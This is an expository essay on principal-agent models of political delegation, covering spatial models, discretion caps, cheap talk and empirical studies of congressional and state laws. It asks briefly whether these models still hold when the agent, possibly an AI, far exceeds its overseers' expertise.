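# Principal-agent theory of political delegation when the agent far exceeds its principals' expertise

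## How political science models delegation

Delegation occurs when the person or body entitled to make a decision hands it over to someone else. Voters delegate to representatives, legislatures to regulators, and patients to doctors. Economists and political scientists study these arrangements using principal-agent theory, a family of models, most of them mathematical. The principal hands over the decision, and the agent makes it on the principal's behalf. The agent typically knows more about the matter, which is why the principal involves it, but the principal has reason to worry because the agent typically also wants something a little different.

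Political scientists developed their principal-agent models mainly for the US Congress and the federal agencies. Agency officials know more than legislators, but both are human, and a determined legislator can usually learn enough to follow the officials' arguments. It is much less clear how far the models apply to an agent vastly more expert than anyone overseeing it, and the prospect of advanced AI makes the question practical. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody examined this assumption because it had always held.

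### Principals, agents and the price of delegating

In 1988 Congress wanted to close some military bases. Members knew less than the Defense Department about which bases mattered, and they knew that a bill that takes jobs from a few named districts rarely passes. The Democratic majority did not want to let the department choose the bases, because it remembered the closings after Vietnam as falling mostly on Democrats. Congress settled on an independent commission of twelve, as Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) recount in *Delegating Powers*. No more than half of the commission's staff could be former Defense Department employees, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. Congress could reject the commission's list within 45 working days, but only as a whole. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and the House voted down a motion to disapprove the list by a wide margin.

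Congress was the principal here and the commission was its agent. The commission's discretion, meaning the range of policies it could choose without further permission, covered any list that met the statutory conditions. Congress delegated partly for expertise and partly to protect itself from its own vote-trading. Most of the formal models leave out the second motive.

An agent has hidden information when it knows something about the consequences of a decision that the principal does not. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot see, such as how carefully an inspector looked before signing the form. Political delegation is mostly a problem of hidden information. An agency publishes its regulations, but outsiders struggle to check whether the facts called for them.

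The political scientist McCubbins (1999), in *Abdication or Delegation?*, distinguishes agency loss from agency costs. Agency loss is how much worse the outcome is for the principal than if the agent had used its knowledge wholly in the principal's interest. Agency costs are the salaries and expenses of having an agent, plus the effort of managing and monitoring it. Economists often use the terms differently. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in an influential 1976 article on the firm, used "agency costs" for the total, which *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) breaks down into monitoring costs, bonding costs (what the agent spends to assure the principal of its good conduct) and a residual loss, which is roughly what McCubbins means by agency loss.

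McCubbins argues that an agency loss occurs only when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to overturn the decision afterwards. The base-closing law let Congress overturn the decision afterwards, but only by rejecting the whole list of closures.

Democracies delegate through a chain. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman 2003) traces four stages of it in 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Everyone in the middle of the chain is an agent of those before them and a principal to those after them. So if a minister cannot tell what the ministry is doing, voters have a problem too, even if the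 minister is entirely loyal to them.

### The spatial model

The standard mathematical treatment places policies and outcomes on a line. Let *p* be the policy, say the strictness of an emissions rule, and let *x* be the outcome, the balance of clean air and industrial cost that the rule produces. Between them stands a shock *w*, which covers everything about chemistry and the economy that makes a rule turn out harsher or milder than it looks on paper:

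*x* = *p* + *w*

The agent sees *w*, while the principal knows only how likely each value is. The principal wants *x* = 0 and loses *x*², so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. The agent wants *x* = *b*, where *b* is its bias, and loses (*x* − *b*)². The principal either sets *p* itself or lets the agent set it, and then the game ends.

Suppose *w* is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and *b* = 1. If the principal keeps the decision, its best choice is *p* = 0, because any other choice hurts more in one case than it helps in the other. An agent free to choose any policy picks the one that brings the outcome to 1.

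| Who decides | Shock *w* | Policy *p* | Outcome *x* | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | +2 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| Principal | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Agent | +2 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Agent | −2 | +3 | +1 | 1 |

Delegation cuts the principal's loss from 4 to 1. The remaining 1 is the agency loss, because an unbiased agent with the same knowledge would have brought the outcome to 0. If the bias had been 3, the principal's loss under delegation would have been 9, and the principal would have done better deciding without the information.

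The general rule follows in two lines. If *w* averages zero and has variance σ², a principal who sets *p* expects to lose *p*² + σ², which is smallest at *p* = 0, where it equals σ². An agent sets *p* = *b* − *w*, so the outcome is *b* whatever the shock, and the principal loses *b*². Full delegation beats no delegation when *b*² is less than σ². The chapter *Delegation* (2013), in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, describes the same trade-off in words: the agent fits policy better to the state of the world but may fit it to the wrong goal. (A principal can usually do better than either extreme by granting limited discretion.)

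The arithmetic also gives reason to be wary of chains of delegation. Suppose the shock is the same, but voters want an outcome of 0, their legislator wants 1 and the legislator's agency wants 2. Each delegate is only 1 away from whoever appointed it, and the legislator gains by delegating. But the outcome is 2, so the voters lose 4, exactly what they would have lost by setting the policy themselves without knowing the shock. A long chain need not be bad, because biases in opposite directions would cancel, but biases in the same direction add up, and the loss grows with the square of their sum.

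Much of this does not depend on the particular formula. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) allows the outcome to be any function of policy and shock, provided that for every shock exactly one policy leads to each outcome. It also allows people's losses to grow in any way with the outcome's distance from the one they prefer. The principal still compares the gamble of setting policy without knowing the shock with the known bias of an informed agent.

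The basic model assumes that the principal knows *b*, which is a tolerable simplification when the agent is a human adviser. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* points out that a politician can look at a human adviser's record, affiliations and declared commitments, but cannot inspect a language model's training data or training objectives. A language model's political leanings may also shift from one version to the next. Not knowing what an agent wants is a different problem from not knowing what policies do, though a principal could easily have both.

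### Where the models came from

The German sociologist Max Weber raised this worry before anyone modeled it mathematically. He held that officials guard what he called "the superiority of the professionally informed" by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, take him to mean that a legislature that delegates to experts has in effect given its authority away. They contrast this with the view of later scholars, who thought legislators had ample means to discipline officials through budgets, appointments and procedure. Lupia and McCubbins think both camps assumed an answer to the central question of whether legislators can learn enough to use those means well.

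A general theory of agency dates from the early 1970s. According to Mitnick (2006), *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, the economist Stephen Ross and Mitnick himself, then a doctoral student in political science, arrived at it independently at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross treated agency as a problem of pay, in which the principal needs a fee schedule that makes the agent do what the principal prefers. Mitnick was more interested in institutions. He argued that perfect obedience is not worth the effort of securing it, so societies tolerate some disobedience and build norms and organisations to deal with it. Ross also used the name "ice cream cone problem" for the case of an agent that is willing to serve but does not know which flavour the principal likes. The spatial model avoids this problem by assuming the agent knows that the principal wants 0.

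Mitnick has a stake in the claim that he was first, but he quotes the sociologist Susan Shapiro as dating the two beginnings to the same year. Shapiro (2005), in *Agency Theory*, makes clear that the economic version prevailed, describing it as casting "a very long shadow" over the social sciences. Mitnick dates its widespread adoption in political science to a 1984 article by Terry Moe. Scholars of Congress were by then arguing over whether legislators controlled the agencies they had created, and the new vocabulary suited that dispute. Models of discretion followed in the 1990s, when Kathleen Bawn and, separately, Epstein and O'Halloran built the framework that most later work extends.

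In *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, Moe (2012) himself calls the progress "astonishing" but complains that technical issues had taken over and that a standardised theory was pushing fundamental aspects of bureaucracy aside. The treatment of expertise is a fair example of how standardisation can hide such aspects.

### Four senses of "expertise gap"

In the worked case the whole difference between expert and layperson is one number, *w*. Outside the model, the phrase "the agent knows far more than the principal" can mean at least four things:

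1. The principal's uncertainty about what policies will do is wide.
2. Seeing one of the agent's policies tells the principal little about the others.
3. The principal cannot judge, even afterwards, whether the results were good.
4. The principal does not know what actions the agent could take.

The classic models mainly vary how uncertain the principal is, represented by the variance σ². Their standard result, which Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2005) restate in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, is that the less a legislature knows about the consequences of policy, the more authority it delegates. Taken literally, this means that a sufficiently ignorant principal should delegate everything to an agent of almost any bias. In Boehmke and colleagues' model, the legislator can learn the state of the world exactly by incurring a fixed cost, which they interpret as holding hearings. The less the legislator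 knows, the more valuable hearings become. Such a model does not distinguish a legislator who has not studied an issue from one who could never understand it.

In this model, a single policy choice reveals everything the agent knows, however uncertain the principal was beforehand. In the table's example, a principal who sees the agent choose *p* = −1 and knows that *b* = 1 can work out that *w* = 2, and would then like to replace the policy with −2. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, calls expertise of this kind "invertible" and regards it as an artefact of treating expertise as a single piece of information. Callander and Lambert (2016) trace that treatment to a famous 1982 model of expert advice by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In Callander and Lambert's own model, the expert knows a continuum of linked facts, one for each possible policy, so the gap between expert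 and layperson is much greater. Similarly, a patient who learns that one drug worked learns something about similar drugs, but far less than a pharmacologist knows.

A principal can be very ignorant of both these kinds of things and still be able to judge results. The same patient can tell whether the pain has stopped. McCubbins relies on something similar when he argues that legislators need not master technical details, so long as they can infer with some accuracy whether an agency is serving their interests. But *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) quotes a stricter standard formulation, in which accountability means rewarding or punishing the agent by comparing its choice with what the principal would have wanted "in the realized state". To make that comparison, the principal must eventually learn what circumstances the agent actually faced.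 Seeing the outcome isn't enough, because a bad outcome may be the best that anyone could have achieved, and a good one may still be worse than what was possible. The one-shot spatial model leaves this problem out, because it ends before the principal could reward or punish the agent.

Lupia and McCubbins's central claim is that delegation becomes abdication exactly when the agent's hidden knowledge is so great that legislators cannot tell its beneficial actions from its harmful ones. Rost argues that delegation to central banks and regulators works because legislatures and electorates can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the authority back. With AI, in Rost's account, a radical gap in capability threatens to reverse the relationship, so that the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. This argument is conceptual, without a model,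 and it depends on what "radical" means. It requires a principal that cannot recognise success. A very large σ² is not enough, because a principal can know next to nothing beforehand and still recognise success.

Ignorance of the agent's possible actions gets the least attention of the four. In the spatial model, both sides know every available policy, and the principal is unsure only what outcome each would produce. A principal facing a much more capable agent may not know which policies are available. Economists who study contracts have a partial answer. Suppose a contract pays the agent a quarter of whatever it produces, and the principal knows only that some action would leave the agent with an expected gain of at least 10 after its own costs. The agent will then choose an action that leaves it at least that well off. Its quarter of expected output must therefore be at least 10, and the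 principal's three quarters at least 30, whatever else the agent is able to do. This guarantee requires an output that the principal can measure and divide, and few of the decisions that legislatures delegate produce one.

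## The trade-off between an agent's information and the principal's control

A legislature that cannot pay an agency by results can still restrict what the agency may do. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs without returning to Congress, but by no more than 50 percent. When Congress raised Social Security benefits in 1973, it fixed the increase at 11 percent, which left officials nothing to decide. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. Epstein and O'Halloran use these examples to ask why Congress allows so much discretion in some areas and so little in others. Their answer comes from a game-theoretic model that they published in 1994, extended in *Delegating Powers* and then tested on 257 postwar laws.

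### A limit on how far policy may move

The book's version of the game includes a congressional committee and a president, but the core has one principal and one agent, and it reuses the spatial model. The outcome is *x* = *p* + *w*, the principal wants 0, and the agent wants *b*, which is positive here. The principal takes the agent as given, since choosing between agents is a separate problem. Play runs in this order:

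1. The principal, who does not know *w*, sets a limit *d*. The agent may choose any policy between −*d* and *d*.
2. The agent learns *w*.
3. The agent picks the permitted policy that brings the outcome as close as possible to *b*.

The shock *w* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*R* and *R*, so *R* measures how little the principal knows. The principal's expected loss is *R*²/3 if it keeps the decision and, as before, *b*² if it delegates fully. Full delegation is therefore better than none as long as *b* is less than *R*/√3, about 58 percent of *R*.

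To find the best limit, suppose *b* is smaller than *R*, and look at the upper limit alone for a moment. The agent wants *p* = *b* − *w*, so it runs into the limit when the shock is very low. Policy then stays at *d*, and the outcome is *d* + *w*. Across these cases the outcomes spread evenly from *d* − *R*, at the lowest possible shock, up to *b*, where the limit stops mattering. Raising *d* a little raises all of them by the same amount. That helps the principal if their average is below 0 and hurts if it is above 0, so the principal does best when the average is exactly 0. This requires *d* − *R* = −*b*, or

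*d*\* = *R* − *b*

The lower limit then never constrains the agent, because the lowest policy the agent ever wants is *b* − *R*, which equals −*d*\*. In practice, the principal caps policy only on the side towards which the agent leans.

With *b* = 2 and *R* = 10, the limit is 8. The agent gets what it wants whenever the shock is above −6, which happens four-fifths of the time, and the principal loses 4. When the shock is below −6, policy is 8, the outcome falls somewhere between −2 and 2, and the principal loses 4/3 on average. The expected loss is 3.47. In general the limit binds with probability *b*/*R*, and the principal's expected loss is

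*b*²(1 − *b*/*R*) + (*b*²/3)(*b*/*R*) = *b*² − (2/3)*b*³/*R*

Under the formula for *d*\*, a less informed principal grants more discretion, a standard result that political scientists call the uncertainty principle. Discretion also shrinks as bias grows, and at *b* = *R* the principal delegates nothing. According to the 1994 article, as quoted in Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, Congress grants only minimal discretion as its informational disadvantage shrinks and its power to revise policy afterwards grows, whatever the difference in preferences. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in the law review article *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, write that legislators set limits so that the costs and benefits of delegating balance at the margin, and that they rarely if ever delegate without any constraint.

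Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, compared every rule that turns an informed party's report into a decision, including rules that decide partly by lottery. They found that none does better than a simple cap when shocks are evenly distributed and losses are squared, as here. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, gives an intuition for part of this result. If a principal banned some middling policies but allowed more extreme ones, an agent who wanted a banned policy would have to choose one on either side of the gap. This would make outcomes more variable without improving them on average.

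### Keeping the expert as an adviser

The principal could instead keep the decision and ask the expert what *w* is. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser faces no penalty for any report and the report binds nobody. Take *b* = 2 and *R* = 10 again, and suppose the principal believed whatever it heard. An adviser who saw a shock of 5 would report 3. The principal would set policy at −3, and the outcome would be 2, which is what the adviser wants. A principal who expected this would add 2 to every report, and the adviser would then understate the shock by 4. Each further correction would lead to a larger understatement, so the adviser cannot credibly report an exact number.

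The adviser can credibly give a vague report. Suppose it says only whether the shock is below or above 4. If it says "below", the principal knows that the shock is between −10 and 4, with an average of −3, and sets policy at 3. If it says "above", the principal sets policy at −7. The adviser can no longer move policy by just the amount it wants, because the only lie available moves policy by 10. If the shock is 5, the truth leads to an outcome of −2 and the lie to an outcome of 8. The adviser wants 2, and −2 is closer, so it tells the truth. The dividing line has to be at 4 because, at that shock, the two reports lead to outcomes of −3 and 7, which are equally far from 2. The principal's average loss is the variance that remains after the report, about 12.3.

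Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in every equilibrium the adviser reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist; the theorem stands.) With evenly distributed shocks, each interval must be 4*b* (here 8) wider than the one before it, so the range from −10 to 10 has room for at most two, with widths 6 and 14. The wider interval calls for a stricter policy, which the adviser would like anyway, so the principal learns more when the adviser reports against its own leanings.

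The principal's loss is thus 12.3 when an expert with a bias of 2 only advises, but 4 when the same expert decides. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that, in general, a principal does better to delegate than to take advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the evenly distributed case, advice carries information only if *b* is less than half of *R*, while full delegation is worthwhile until *b* reaches 58 percent of *R*. So whenever the expert could tell the principal anything useful, the principal would do better to let the expert decide.

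A better-organised conversation can narrow the gap only slightly. Goltsman and colleagues studied a neutral mediator who hears the expert's report and makes a recommendation that the principal is free to ignore. The best mediator adds random noise, because an expert has less reason to distort a report whose effect is uncertain. In the running example, their equations imply that no mediator can bring the principal's loss below 12. When the bias is small relative to the uncertainty, as it is here, several rounds of direct conversation can match the best mediator but not beat it.

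The obstacle in all these arrangements is that the principal remains free to act on what it learns. Delegation works better because the principal gives up that freedom. Once the agent has chosen a policy, a principal that knows the agent's bias can infer the shock and will want to correct the policy. If the agent expected this correction, it would choose a different policy, and the parties would return to cheap talk. The principal can therefore limit its loss to 4 by delegating only if it can commit to leaving the agent's choice in place.

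Dessein finds that keeping even a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose the principal may reject the agent's proposal and return to *p* = 0. If the agent always proposed the policy it really wanted, the principal could work out the shock from the proposal. It would then veto whenever the shock was between −2 and 2, because doing nothing would leave the outcome closer to 0. An agent facing a shock of −1 wants a policy of 3 but can foresee the veto, so it has reason to propose slightly more than 4, as if the shock were below −2.

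How well a veto works depends largely on the policy that takes effect after it, though. Tanner cites a proof by Tymofiy Mylovanov that a veto can achieve the same result as the best cap if the principal chooses this fallback policy well. In the example, the right fallback is 8. A veto would then bring the outcome to 8 + *w*, which is worse for the principal than 2 whenever the shock is above −6. The principal would not want to use the veto in those cases, so the agent could choose freely.

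Dessein's result has exceptions. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one whose bias runs in the opposite direction. The senior's filtering makes the junior more willing to reveal information, and for some combinations of preferences the minister does better to listen than to delegate. Listening and delegating can also lead to the same decision. Deimen and Szalay describe a setting in which the decision-maker takes the expert's advice at face value, so the expert gets its way whoever formally holds the authority. Similarly, if a minister facing a yes-or-no decision has no information of her own and would follow either recommendation, the adviser recommends the answer it prefers and in effect makes the decision.

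### When the principal's ignorance grows

Now let the principal become a hundred times more ignorant while the agent's bias stays at 2. The principal's expected losses are as follows, taking advice at its most informative:

| Arrangement | *R* = 10 | *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 33.3 | 333,333 |
| Advice | 12.3 | 1,333 |
| Full delegation | 4 | 4 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 3.47 | 3.995 |

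The cap now does little for the principal. At *R* = 10 it removes 13 percent of the loss from full delegation, but at *R* = 1,000 it removes only about an eighth of one percent. The best limit at *R* = 1,000 is 998, and the agent reaches it in one case out of 500. Epstein and O'Halloran's claim that legislators almost never delegate without constraint still holds formally, because the optimal *d* always rules something out, but omitting the constraint would make almost no difference to the legislature.

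Advice becomes worse relative to full delegation as *R* grows. The principal's loss under advice is about three times the loss under full delegation at *R* = 10 and about 333 times at *R* = 1,000. The loss under full delegation stays constant as *R* grows. The adviser's reports do become more detailed, with 22 intervals at *R* = 1,000, the narrowest about 7 wide and the widest about 175. But the range grows faster than the number of intervals, so the loss under advice grows roughly in proportion to *R*, approaching (2/3)*bR*.

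Compared with having no expert, however, advice becomes more valuable as *R* grows. It eliminates 63 percent of the loss from ignorance at *R* = 10 and 99.6 percent at *R* = 1,000. At *R* = 1,000, a principal without an expert typically misses its target by 577, one with an adviser by 37, and one that delegates by 2. Whether 37 is tolerable depends on the units. A principal might well accept it if it has a reason the game leaves out, such as a constitutional duty, to keep the final decision.

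### How far the result carries

The table supports giving a free hand to any expert whose subject is obscure enough only because it holds *b* at 2 while *R* rises. If the bias rose in step, to 200, the four losses at *R* = 1,000 would be 333,333, about 123,333, 40,000 and 34,667. These are the figures for *R* = 10 multiplied by 10,000, and a cap again reduces the loss from full delegation by 13 percent. The comparison between arrangements depends only on the ratio of *b* to *R*. More ignorance therefore favours delegation only if the conflict of interest does not grow along with it, which the game does not guarantee. A minister and an agency might agree about a familiar pollutant, where the plausible outcomes lie close together, but disagree sharply about a new technology whose possible effects are much more varied.

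*R* describes the principal, not the agent's ability. The agent already knows *w* exactly, so a more capable agent could not know it any better. If a less capable agent observed the shock with some error, the principal would lose *b*² plus the variance of that error under full delegation. Replacing this agent with one that observes the shock perfectly would remove that variance from the loss, but any further improvement in the agent would be worth nothing. The game cannot represent an agent that is more capable in other ways, such as knowing of policies that the principal has never considered or understanding many policies whose effects cannot be inferred from one another.

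Under full delegation, the loss from an agent's bias can therefore far exceed the gain from its expertise. At *R* = 10 the principal loses 33.3 without any expertise, so that is the most any agent's expertise can save it. The loss from bias has no maximum. It is 36 for a bias of 6, which is enough to cancel the whole gain from expertise, and 3,600 for a bias of 60. A principal that knows the bias can tighten the limit, to zero if necessary, and so never has to lose more than 33.3.

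But the principal has to know the bias to set the right limit. Suppose that at *R* = 1,000 the principal believes *b* is 2 and sets the limit at 998, when *b* is really 100. It loses about 9,660 instead of the 4 it expected. Delegating is still much better than keeping the decision, since the break-even bias is 577, but the limit barely protects the principal from its mistake.

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, ask how voters should limit a politician whose bias they do not know. Their example is defence spending, where the politician knows how serious the external threat is but may be more or less hawkish than the typical voter. The bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*T* and *T*, and the threat anywhere between −*R* and *R*. If voters must either give the politician complete freedom or decide for themselves, they should give freedom only when *T* is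 less than *R*, meaning that they know more about the politician's bias than about the threat. They do better still with a constitution that sets both a cap and a floor, each *R* − *T*/2 away from the policy they would choose themselves. Germany's Basic Law contains a cap of this sort, limiting the federal structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP outside emergencies.

Under Laussel and Long's state-uncertainty principle, discretion widens as voters know less about the world. Under their bias-uncertainty principle, it narrows as voters know less about the politician. These effects can oppose each other. When *T* is as large as *R*, an unrestrained politician is no better for voters than deciding without information, but a cap and floor at *R*/2 reduce the loss by about 42 percent. Limits barely help against a small bias of known size and direction, but they help a great deal, however large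 *R* becomes, when voters know as little about an agent's aims as about its subject.

These limits apply equally to every politician. Tanner considers whether a principal could instead offer agents a choice of rules that gets them to reveal their bias. Suppose the principal knows which way the agent leans but not how strongly. It could let the agent choose between a plain range of policies with a low cap and a range with a higher cap but a gap in the middle. A mildly biased agent may accept the gap, because it expects to use policies at both ends. A strongly biased agent has little use for the low end and dislikes losing the middle, so it picks the plain range. American telephone regulators did something similar when they let the regional Bell companies choose between price caps and various plans for sharing earnings. But the gap makes outcomes more variable, and Tanner proves that a sufficiently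 risk-averse principal does best to offer everyone the same cap. In both models the principal knows how likely each bias is, which is a lot to know about an unfamiliar agent.

The principal also has to know *R*, the extent of its own ignorance. Suppose it correctly believes that the agent's bias is 2 but thinks *R* is 10 when it is really 1,000. It will set the limit at 8, and its expected loss will be about 325,400, almost as much as if it had never hired the expert. The opposite mistake, setting a limit of 998 when *R* is really 10, raises the loss only from 3.47 to 4. A principal that is sure of its agent's bias but unsure of its own ignorance should therefore lean towards giving the agent more discretion. If it is also unsure of the bias, a limit this loose can raise its loss by far more than half a unit.

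## What enacted laws show about expertise and discretion

In the model, discretion is a single number, *d*, and a legislature grants more discretion when it knows less or when the agent's aims are closer to its own. If the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had limited benzene in workplace air to one part per million, the secretary of labor would have had little to decide, and the courts would have overturned any other limit. Congress set no figure, so the secretary had much more freedom. Because statutes don't state a value for *d*, researchers testing the model have to put numbers on such differences across many laws. They then have to compare those numbers with measures of how far the legislature's aims differ from the agent's and how little the legislature knows.

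### Coding 257 laws

Epstein and O'Halloran began with a list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990, which the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled for a different purpose. They added the important laws of 1991 and 1992 and removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with inadequate summaries, which left 257. They then counted the major provisions listed in each law's summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress.

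Their delegation ratio is the share of a law's major provisions that give discretionary authority to the executive branch. They also checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint, including time limits, spending limits, reporting requirements, public hearings, appeals procedures and legislative vetoes. The constraint index is the share of the fourteen that appear in the law, multiplied by the delegation ratio. Total discretion is the delegation ratio minus the constraint index. Suppose a law has 40 major provisions, 20 of which delegate authority, and contains 7 of the 14 constraints. Its delegation ratio is 0.5, its constraint index is 0.25, and its total discretion is 0.25.

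The average law had 45 major provisions, delegated authority in 28 percent of them, and scored 0.18 on the discretion index. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, while 25 delegated no authority. Epstein and O'Halloran use these figures against critics who accuse Congress of giving its power away wholesale. But the index gives every provision the same weight, and one clause telling an agency to set a national air standard may matter more than thirty others. It also counts a duty to file reports the same as a veto over the agency's rules. The index is therefore better for comparing laws than for measuring how much power Congress has given up.

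The number of laws that score zero, 25, also depends on the method. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, searched the text of significant laws from 1947 to 2016 and a database of agencies' regulatory activity, and found that more than 99 percent of the laws delegate to agencies. The two results probably differ because a summary of major provisions leaves out minor grants of authority. For example, a tax law that scores zero may still leave many details to the Treasury.

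### Conflict, committees and complexity

Epstein and O'Halloran used multiple regression to estimate how discretion varied with conflict between Congress and the president, the makeup of the committee behind the bill, and the complexity of the subject.

Under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers, discretion was about 0.04 lower, roughly a fifth of the average score of 0.18. According to Wikisum, Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress delegated more to independent agencies and commissions when government was divided, so it did not simply keep the decisions it withheld from the president's departments.

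Congress also delegated more when a bill came from a committee whose majority-party members were unrepresentative of their party. Bills from the Agriculture Committee, which has long overrepresented farm interests, gave the executive branch considerable authority. Congress has experts on its committees, but it may delegate to an agency because it trusts those experts less than the agency. The simple model omits this choice between sources of expertise, because its principal either relies on the agent or decides without expert advice.

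Complexity is the variable closest to the expertise gap, and it is the hardest to measure. Epstein and O'Halloran measured it by counting committee hearings, on the assumption that committees with more complex subjects hold more of them. Committees averaged about 75 hearings per two-year Congress, with a range from under 3 to 125. An additional 50 hearings were associated with about 0.05 more discretion. The relationship was in the same direction when they counted only oversight hearings, and when they used the breadth of a committee's jurisdiction instead. Conflict, committee makeup and complexity had effects of roughly similar size.

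The number of hearings is a flawed measure of a subject's difficulty because legislators also learn from hearings. A committee that holds many may face a difficult subject but also be unusually well informed about it. If a subject were so obscure that legislators learned nothing from hearings, they would have little reason to hold any, and the subject would count as simple.

Tax law fits poorly with the claim that Congress delegates complex matters. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 major provisions and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 had 80, and by Epstein and O'Halloran's count none of them delegated any authority. They explain that legislators gain politically from granting tax breaks to particular industries, so they have reason to master the details. By contrast, legislators get little credit when planes do not crash, nearly everyone wants fewer accidents, and failures are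 easy to detect. Congress therefore has good reason to delegate airline safety even if it has all the expertise it needs.

Epstein and O'Halloran remark that defence, the environment and health, where discretion was high, "have only a political downside" for legislators. Congress could have delegated these subjects either to avoid blame or to get expert decisions, so the link between complexity and discretion is harder to interpret. Against the blame-avoidance theory, they point out that Congress writes its own detailed laws on contentious matters such as taxes and the minimum wage. That is a fair argument that blame avoidance is not the only motive, but it does not show how much of the delegation in complex areas is due to expertise.

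Average discretion fell between 1947 and 1992 even though government was taking on more complex work, which also conflicts with a simple reading of the model. The delegation ratio stayed roughly constant while constraints increased. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that legislators, whose number was fixed, could no longer oversee everything and so enlisted interest groups, courts and other officials to help. If so, Congress added constraints in response to growing complexity.

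### Counting words

In their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion*, John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the number of words in a statute. They reasoned that a longer statute gives officials more detailed instructions and so less discretion. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, longer statutes contain more language about what policy should be than about the procedures for carrying it out, and procedural language is even rarer in Europe than in the United States. The word count therefore mainly measures substantive instructions, whereas most of Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen constraints are procedural.

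Huber and Shipan's main American evidence came from state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. All the states play an important part in Medicaid policy, and conditions changed suddenly in the mid-1990s, so Huber and Shipan could study how different state legislatures dealt with the same basic issue (*The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, 2012).

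Their theory predicts longer statutes when legislators and officials disagree more and when the legislature has more capacity to write detailed laws. The two can interact, since a legislature may distrust an agency but lack the staff or skill to constrain it in detail. The theory predicts shorter statutes when legislators have other ways to control officials and, in presidential systems, when the two chambers disagree, presumably because the chambers struggle to settle the details.

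Huber and Shipan report that political and institutional conditions significantly affected how state majorities designed these laws. In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* (2012), they add that their case study of Michigan confirms the importance of divided government. For parliamentary systems, they studied European labour laws, and according to Wikisum's notes, the effects of conflict and capacity held there too.

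Studying a single subject makes the evidence on conflict more convincing, because differences between subjects cannot explain why one state's law is longer than another's. But it holds technical complexity nearly constant, so the Medicaid comparison barely tests whether legislatures delegate more when the subject is harder. Differences in legislative capacity are more relevant to the expertise gap, because the principal's abilities vary while the subject stays the same. The prediction that less capable legislatures leave more to officials fits the uncertainty principle, though a legislature with more staff has more time to write laws as well as more knowledge. The prediction about disagreeing chambers does not depend on expertise, since officials can gain discretion because their principals cannot agree.

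### Larger samples and a partly failed test

Researchers have since used software to classify more legislation than they could read themselves. For *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation*, Bussing, Lerner and Spell (2022) had people label 2,098 sections of bills by whether each section delegated authority to an agency. They trained a neural network on these labels and applied it to every bill in the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, including bills that failed. The network classified about 90 percent of test sections correctly.

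These results cast doubt on word count as a measure of discretion. Among nearly 140,000 bill sections from the first of the two Congresses, a statistical model that used only length found only 28 percent of the sections that the network classified as delegating. Longer sections were more likely to delegate, but longer bills had a slightly smaller share of delegating sections. Bussing and colleagues infer that much of the text in long bills may be unrelated to delegation. They acknowledge that their network detects grants of authority but not the restrictions on them, which Huber and Shipan wanted to measure. Length may also be more informative when all the laws deal with one subject, as the Medicaid laws did.

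The same study found less support for the effect of divided government. The United States moved from divided to unified government in 2009, when Barack Obama took office with a Democratic Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran's results suggest that delegation should then have risen. Bussing and colleagues found that this shift explained less of the variation in delegation than lasting differences in agencies' ideology and independence from the president. One change of government is a small test, especially during a financial crisis, and Congress may treat landmark laws differently from ordinary bills. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that party control of the presidency is a good measure of how far a particular agency's aims differ from Congress's.

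Evidence from US states supports the standard theory more. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) used software that analyses grammar. It counted "the governor shall" followed by an active verb as a delegation and "the governor shall not" as a constraint. They found that legislatures delegated more, minus constraints, to governors of their own party.

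Vannoni and colleagues also found that state laws contained more legal provisions after states introduced merit systems, which make officials more independent of politicians. They interpret this as legislators giving stricter instructions to officials they could no longer control as easily. Merit hiring presumably also made officials more competent, which on its own would be a reason to give them more discretion. If so, the loss of control affected how legislators wrote laws more than the gain in competence did.

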